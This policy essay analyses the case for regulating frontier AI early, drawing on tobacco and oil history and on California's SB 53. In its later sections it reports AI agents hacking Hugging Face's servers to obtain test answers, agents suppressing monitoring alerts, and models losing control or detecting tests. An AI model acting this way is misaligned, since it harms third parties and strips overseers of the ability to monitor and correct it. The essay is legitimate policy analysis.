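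Some of the most damaging evidence about social media came from employees. In 2021 Frances Haugen leaked Meta's research on Instagram, including a slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Meta replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such issues, which narrows the finding but doesn't make it reassuring. Later, four current and former employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that Meta hid research on the safety of children using its apps and virtual reality headsets. Staff had worried since 2017 about children lying about their age to use the headsets. The employees said that Meta had deleted or edited evidence of harm, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta said it made any deletions to protect the privacy of minors.

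If the employees are right, this is the closest parallel to the tobacco record at any technology company. The lawyers' advice may then be the most important part, because a disclosure rule cannot make a company reveal data that nobody collected.

The suits against chatbot companies are at an earlier stage. On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide, and it seeks to hold Altman personally liable. That month more than 20 suits were pending against OpenAI. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, had settled. Courts had also refused to let chatbot companies rely on Section 230, which protects websites from liability for users' posts. That defence was weaker for chatbot companies from the start because a chatbot's words come from the company's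 own product.

These cases concern harm to individual users, often teenagers, and provide little evidence about the catastrophic risks that company leaders describe in public. AI companies have the same reason as the cigarette makers to be guarded about present harms, because anything they admit may help the people suing them. OpenAI's estimate of how many users discuss suicide is a welcome exception, though it came two months after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued the company.

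The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The main evidence in the tobacco cases was memos in which scientists and executives wrote down what they believed, whereas much of the evidence in the chatbot cases consists of software logs that perhaps no employee read. Courts will have to decide whether a company knows about a danger that only its software has detected.

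## What the cases share, where they differ, and what they imply for acting early

The table below compares the historical cases with frontier AI as it stood in December 2026.

| Case | Who held the evidence | When outsiders had it | Harm before rules? | Main causes of delay | How reversible the harm was |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Outside researchers on lung cancer, companies on nicotine | 1950 for lung cancer, the 1990s for much of the rest | Yes | Industry allies in Congress, public doubt, addiction | Deaths permanent, though smokers who quit lower their risk |
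| Oil | Companies and outside scientists about equally | 1965 in outline, 1979 in more detail | Yes in the US, but a few countries acted sooner | Cost, the need for many countries to act, public doubt | Hardly at all, since much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries |
| Internet | Engineers, who published it | 1989 for routing | Yes | Each network's security depended on the others | Quick repairs for most software flaws, slow ones for routing |
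| Seat belts and building codes | Everyone, from crashes and earthquakes | Before the rules | Yes | Manufacturers' resistance, cost | Deaths permanent, old buildings expensive to strengthen |
| Pesticides | Manufacturers, who must run tests for regulators | Before sale, if the tests arrive on time | Yes for the system, no for each new chemical | Missing studies, slow reviews | Some injuries permanent |
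| Frontier AI | Developers, for unreleased models and user data | When developers or investigators disclose it | No for the first disclosure laws, yes for any later rules on hacking | Disputes over evidence, lobbying, conflict between states and Washington | Developers can withdraw a model they host but not one whose weights they have published |

In the tobacco and oil cases, outsiders had the most important evidence decades before governments did much with it. AI developers hold more evidence that outsiders cannot get, such as unreleased models and users' conversations. The argument for disclosure therefore applies better to AI than to the industries Bommasani and colleagues draw it from. The argument for acting before any harm occurs has less historical support, since most of the rules in the table came after people had died.

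### The argument in steps

Bommasani and colleagues never set out their historical argument as a series of premises. A fair reconstruction has six:

1. Companies often know more than governments about the risks of what they sell.
2. A company that knows of a serious risk has a motive to hide or dispute it.
3. Governments therefore tend to act later than they should.
4. Acting late costs more, because harm builds up and products become harder to change.
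5. Frontier AI resembles the earlier industries in these respects.
6. The harm that an early rule is likely to prevent outweighs the cost of the rule.

If all six hold, governments should place some duties on AI developers before serious harm is widely visible.

A recent lawsuit supports the claim that AI companies know more than governments. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) describes a complaint that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed in November. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had told the public about only 27 of these cases. No court has tested the allegation, and the totals depend on what one counts as losing control. Still, outsiders would find it hard to discover a gap of that size without a subpoena.

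Companies also have a motive to hide or dispute risks. The tobacco and oil cases show that some act on it, and the mixed record of AI companies gives legislators no reason to assume that AI companies never will. That possibility is enough to justify a rule on verification, even if legislators do not believe that AI companies are hiding risks.

The weakest premise is that governments act late because companies hide or dispute the evidence. Congress weakened the cigarette warning a year after the Surgeon General's report, and senators who fully accepted climate science could still vote against the Kyoto terms because of the cost. California's own behaviour is further evidence against the premise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published warnings about their models by the middle of 2025. Newsom signed a disclosure law that autumn, but he asked for much tougher proposals only in September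 2026, after AI agents had hacked a real company. Better information helps governments that are willing to act, but it seems much less effective at persuading those that are not.

Delay makes some measures more expensive, such as strengthening a hospital or securing the internet's routes. But many software flaws remain cheap to fix later, and an early rule can outlive its usefulness, as the export limits on encryption did. The premise is most convincing for published model weights and shared protocols, and least convincing for detailed rules on how to train a model.

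### Borders, opting out and speed

The working group concedes that AI differs from its positive cases in several ways, and these differences affect what kind of rule makes sense.

Unlike a new school, which California can inspect, an AI model can be downloaded in another country, where the state cannot recall it. But California has unusual reach over developers, because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its rules can therefore bind many of the firms likely to reach a dangerous capability first, but they offer little protection once developers elsewhere catch up. This favours rules that produce information over bans. If a test in San Francisco shows that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, health officials can use the warning even if the next such model comes from another country.

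People also cannot opt out of society-wide effects. A smoker who believes a warning can stop smoking, but a patient cannot protect herself from an AI agent that shuts down her hospital's computers. A law modeled on the cigarette label would therefore fail for AI, however good the label, because it would leave individuals to protect themselves. Publishing a safety plan helps the public only if a regulator, insurer, journalist or court reads it and can act if the plan is bad.

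The third difference is speed. Nine years passed between Volvo's three-point belt and the federal standard that required belts in new cars, and Bommasani and colleagues write that society has "just a fraction of the time" for AI. They take this as a reason to hurry, but rules also become outdated sooner when the technology changes quickly. The vetoed SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and months later the working group noted that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had fallen. In *California SB 53* (2025), the disclosure law that followed, the Legislature found that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation. A fast-moving technology calls for rules that are both early and easy to revise, which is harder to arrange than either alone.

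### How likely the danger has to be

The last premise, that an early rule will probably do more good than harm, depends on how likely the danger is. One cannot estimate that probability from the working group's cases, because they are all dangers that proved real, or from the studies of false alarms, because they cover hazards very unlike AI. But one can still work out how likely a danger must be to justify a given rule.

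The following example is hypothetical. Suppose that a danger may or may not be real, and that if it is, acting early averts 30 more units of harm than acting late. A unit might be a billion dollars. An early rule that costs *C* units is worthwhile if

*p* × 30 > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real. A rule that costs 1 unit passes if *p* is above about 3% (1 ÷ 30). One that costs 20 units passes only above about 67% (20 ÷ 30). Two legislators who both think the danger has a 20% chance of being real should therefore support the cheap rule and oppose the expensive one. A person who demands the same standard of proof for both is making a mistake.

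The example makes the cheap rule look better than it is, because making a company publish its safety plan rarely prevents as much harm as stopping it from doing something dangerous. If the cheap rule averts only 3 units of harm, *p* must be about 33% for the rule to break even. The rule may be more valuable for the information it provides. Suppose *p* is 20% and a disclosure rule averts no harm by itself, but always shows in time whether the danger is real. In one case out of five, the government then imposes the expensive rule, which costs 20 units and averts 30, for a gain of 10. The expected gain is 2 units (0.2 × 10), or 1 unit after subtracting the disclosure rule's cost of 1 unit.

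That result requires accurate tests. Suppose the tests also raise a false alarm in one out of ten cases where there is no danger. The government then imposes the expensive rule by mistake 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.1), which adds an expected cost of 1.6 units and turns the gain of 1 into a loss of 0.6. Acting on the alarms would still be reasonable, since 71% of them would be true, but the disclosure rule would have done more harm than good. AI safety tests are immature, so this is a realistic worry and a reason to spend money on better tests as well as on publishing the results.

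Nobody has reliable numbers of this kind for AI. People who disagree about AI rules often disagree mainly about the 30. Someone who thinks human extinction is possible would use a far larger number, which can justify even a very expensive rule at a probability of 1%. Someone who expects AI accidents to resemble ordinary computer failures would use a smaller one. The two could agree about the evidence on current models and the cost of a rule, and still vote in opposite ways.

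### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues think some regulation should come before the evidence that people demand for it. They argue that the existing evidence is skewed because companies choose what to disclose and researchers study what is easy to measure. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users after its launch in February 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Rare disasters are also missing from the record until they happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected the warnings partly because of those successes.

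Some rules would correct the skew by requiring companies to test their models and report the results. If legislators reject those rules because there is little evidence of danger, the evidence will remain limited and their decision will continue to appear justified.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. A substantive rule limits what developers may do with their systems, and a process rule limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but think it is a reason to introduce a label sooner, since the label adds to what people know.

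They list 15 process goals, including registering large models with the government, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protections and reports of serious incidents. By their count, the European Union had fully met nine of these goals by February 2025, and the United States had met one, by having a national institute for AI safety.

Most of the 15 proposals deal with documentation, and the tobacco papers illustrate why. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down a product's dangers, because what they write may turn up in court. To counter this, Casper and colleagues would require companies to assess risks as well as publish the assessments, and would let courts compare a company's documents with its competitors'. A developer that tested much less than its rivals would then look negligent. This is a good answer to deliberate ignorance, though a company could still run a weak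 test and hope its rivals do the same.

Casper and colleagues also reply to two objections. The first is that the 15 goals would burden developers, and they answer that the leading companies have already promised to do several of these things. The second is that process rules will lead to heavier ones. They respond that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded legislators, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. The second reply is convincing, but in the first they underestimate how burdensome a process can be. A 1970 American law regulates only process, requiring federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects without forbidding harmful ones. In 2020 a White House office found that the full studies took four and a half years on average. Registering a model would take very little effort, but having to finish an outside assessment before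 release could delay a product for months.

Rules about process are also hard to separate from rules about substance. Casper and colleagues want developers to document whether they have a procedure for shutting down a model. A law could go further by requiring such a procedure, and further still by letting the state use it.

Lawsuits are another way to act under uncertainty. In *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report*, Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) told the working group that liability works well in such conditions. A developer that is liable for harm pays only if the harm happens, so only the developer, which knows most about the risk, has to estimate its probability in advance. They also warned against shielding companies from lawsuits in exchange for following approved practices, because nobody yet knows which practices work. Liability deters least when the potential harm is largest,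 because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

### The case for waiting

Casper and colleagues name Newsom's 2024 veto as an example of the demand for evidence. Newsom objected mainly to basing the law on model size, and he has since moved much closer to the bill he rejected. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents proposals for mandatory standards, outside testing and an emergency power to shut down models. Because he changed his mind when the evidence changed, his veto message is weak support for an argument against strict rules.

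The investor Martin Casado argued more generally in December 2024 that governments should depart from existing law only once they understand how the risks of AI differ from those of other computer systems. Existing law does cover a good deal. Fraud is illegal whether or not a chatbot writes the email, and California is using decades-old statutes against OpenAI. But Casado's test is hard to apply without information from developers, because outsiders cannot compare the dangers of an unreleased model with those of ordinary software unless the developer provides access or results. His argument therefore counts against costly restrictions but gives some support to disclosure.

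Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton raise a deeper objection in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. They write that estimating the probability of disaster from human-level AI "is not meaningful", because there is no past data to check such predictions against. If they are right, there is no value of *p* to put into the calculation above. They are surely right that precise figures deserve little trust. But a legislature still has to decide, and if it rejects a rule that costs 1 unit and could avert a loss of 30, it is acting as though the danger were less than 3% likely. Judging whether a danger is more or less than 3% likely is also easier than estimating its exact probability.

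Narayanan and Kapoor support some early measures. In their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they called for policies that reduce uncertainty and favored making society more resilient over restricting who can have powerful models. Narayanan also reviewed the working group's draft. He and Kapoor still disagree sharply with Casper and colleagues about how dangerous AI may become, but the two sides want similar things on disclosure.

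Soon after the veto, the newsletter Transformer proposed a middle course based on "if-then commitments", in which a developer or a government decides in advance which safeguards must be in place if a model gains a certain capability. For example, if a model can replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, the developer may release it only if determined users reliably fail to get that advice. Until a test finds the capability, the company pays only for planning and testing. This appeals to people who disagree about the danger, because sceptics expect that the expensive safeguards will never be required. The approach fails if the tests miss the capability, which could happen when a model detects that it is being tested. Transformer also argued that it was too early to write particular triggers into law, and that governments should make companies follow their own plans.

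### What California enacted

SB 53 follows that approach fairly closely. It began as a smaller bill, but on 9 July 2025, three weeks after the working group published its report, the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, announced amendments based on the group's recommendations (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. It took effect on 1 January 2026, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation* (2025).

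The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks by an AI system, or a model that escapes human control. They must also report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises these duties. The table below compares the law with the historical cases.

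| What happened in an earlier case | What SB 53 requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarette makers kept test results private | Publication of safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | Passages that developers redact, for example as trade secrets |
| Industry scientists kept quiet about what they believed | Protection for certain employees who report grave dangers | Many other employees, and reports to private evaluators |
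| No outsider checked whether oil companies' plans allowed for carbon limits | Disclosure of how far outsiders assessed a model | Any duty to have an outside assessment |
| After the Morris worm, CERT collected reports of security flaws | Reports of critical incidents to the state's emergency office | Most near misses |
| Officials relaxed the DNA guidelines as evidence came in | Yearly advice from a state department on updating definitions | Power to change them without the legislature |

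The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* guards against some abuses by requiring a developer that redacts a document to describe and justify the redaction and keep the full version for five years. But if a dispute reaches court decades from now, the full version may no longer exist. The tobacco papers that mattered most were often more than 30 years old when they became public.

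The law also protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a rule, as Arnold and colleagues had advised. But Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify. A law limited to staff with safety duties might not have protected many of the people at a cigarette company who knew about the health evidence, since most of them were chemists, lawyers and publicists.

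Verification is the largest gap in SB 53. The working group's motto was "trust but verify", but the law enacted in 2025 relies much more on trusting companies than on checking them. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the shutdown duty among the provisions that legislators dropped, after critics called it technically infeasible and a barrier to openly released models. The law also omits a proposed power for the attorney general to update the rules. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, and must rely on press reports, tips and suspicion.

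New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which its governor signed in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has also passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53's first big test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to Xinhua's account of the state's complaint, the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. The agents were trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test and reached five customer datasets. State officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

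The threshold was high because the law targeted catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Loss of control over a model generally counts as a critical incident only if it hurts someone. The hack hurt nobody, but regulators can learn from such near misses, as California did from the Long Beach earthquake. A law meant to produce evidence should have covered such an event, and fixing this would add little to developers' burden.

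In August, OpenAI itself urged California to go further and require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports one expert's view that the request might also help OpenAI stay ahead, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the same controls. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives. The state can address the competitive concern by limiting the duty to companies that train very capable models, since a start-up that builds on someone else's model has no such training to monitor.

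On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI for misleading the public and creating a public nuisance. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws and seeks court orders, repayment of profits and $2,500 for each violation. This supports the working group's prediction that courts will apply older laws where legislators have left gaps. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

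The lawsuit also exposes a weakness in the working group's claim that openness protects companies in court. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta's case draws on OpenAI's own publications, including its disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A rival's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to publish less, as the cigarette makers' lawyers did in the 1960s. Companies will probably disclose less voluntarily as a result, which strengthens the case for making disclosure compulsory, since they could not then legally avoid the risk by staying silent.

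Some of the working group's members still see SB 53 mainly as a source of evidence. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, described the law as a first step and a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Cuéllar, who also worked on the report, has since joined Anthropic. The idea is sound, but the best-known evidence from the law's first year came from companies' voluntary announcements, METR's investigation and the attorney general's inquiries rather than from the law itself.

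California has begun to fill the gaps. In September Newsom signed two laws, one that lets the state certify independent organisations to verify AI systems and one that regulates AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to be audited, and the register of auditors doesn't start until 2029 (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to study auditors based inside AI labs, a "kill switch", and a wider definition of reportable incidents. The kill switch came from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

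The resulting proposals, published two months later, would need legislation. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028. That is quick compared with the adoption of seat belt requirements, but developers now release several models a year.

### Harms that have already arrived

In June 2025 the working group listed AI-enabled hacking among the risks for which evidence was growing but unclear. By late 2026 government agencies were reporting such attacks. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, Newsweek reported.

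Rules on hacking are therefore no longer early action. The 30 units in the hypothetical example measured the advantage of acting early, which is gone for attacks that have already happened. The danger is now known to be real, but legislators still need to ask whether a given rule would reduce it. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Stricter duties on frontier developers might cut off some of the resold access but would do nothing about open models that people have already downloaded. Helping hospitals and small businesses secure their computers might well prevent more harm per dollar.

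SB 53 was early action on hacking, since Newsom signed it a year before the rise that the British agency described. The danger the legislators anticipated proved real, which counts in favour of their judgement. There is little sign so far that the law prevented any attacks, and it did not require anyone to report the most famous one.

Loss of control is harder to classify. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) covers incidents involving models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, so the behaviour is no longer hypothetical. The damage has been small, though, and it remains uncertain whether such incidents would become catastrophic as models improve. The State of California's September order refers to apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI products, but to no successful attack. Rules on either danger would still come before the worst harm,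 but they would rest on much more evidence than the working group had.

The clearest case of early action now under discussion is California's proposal to give the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A cap could do a lot of harm, because it might delay useful research as well as dangerous research, and nobody has yet seen the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. Having the power to impose a cap does much less harm, as long as developers can predict when the state would use it. Legislators could make this predictable by specifying in advance which test results or incidents would justify a cap and who must confirm them.
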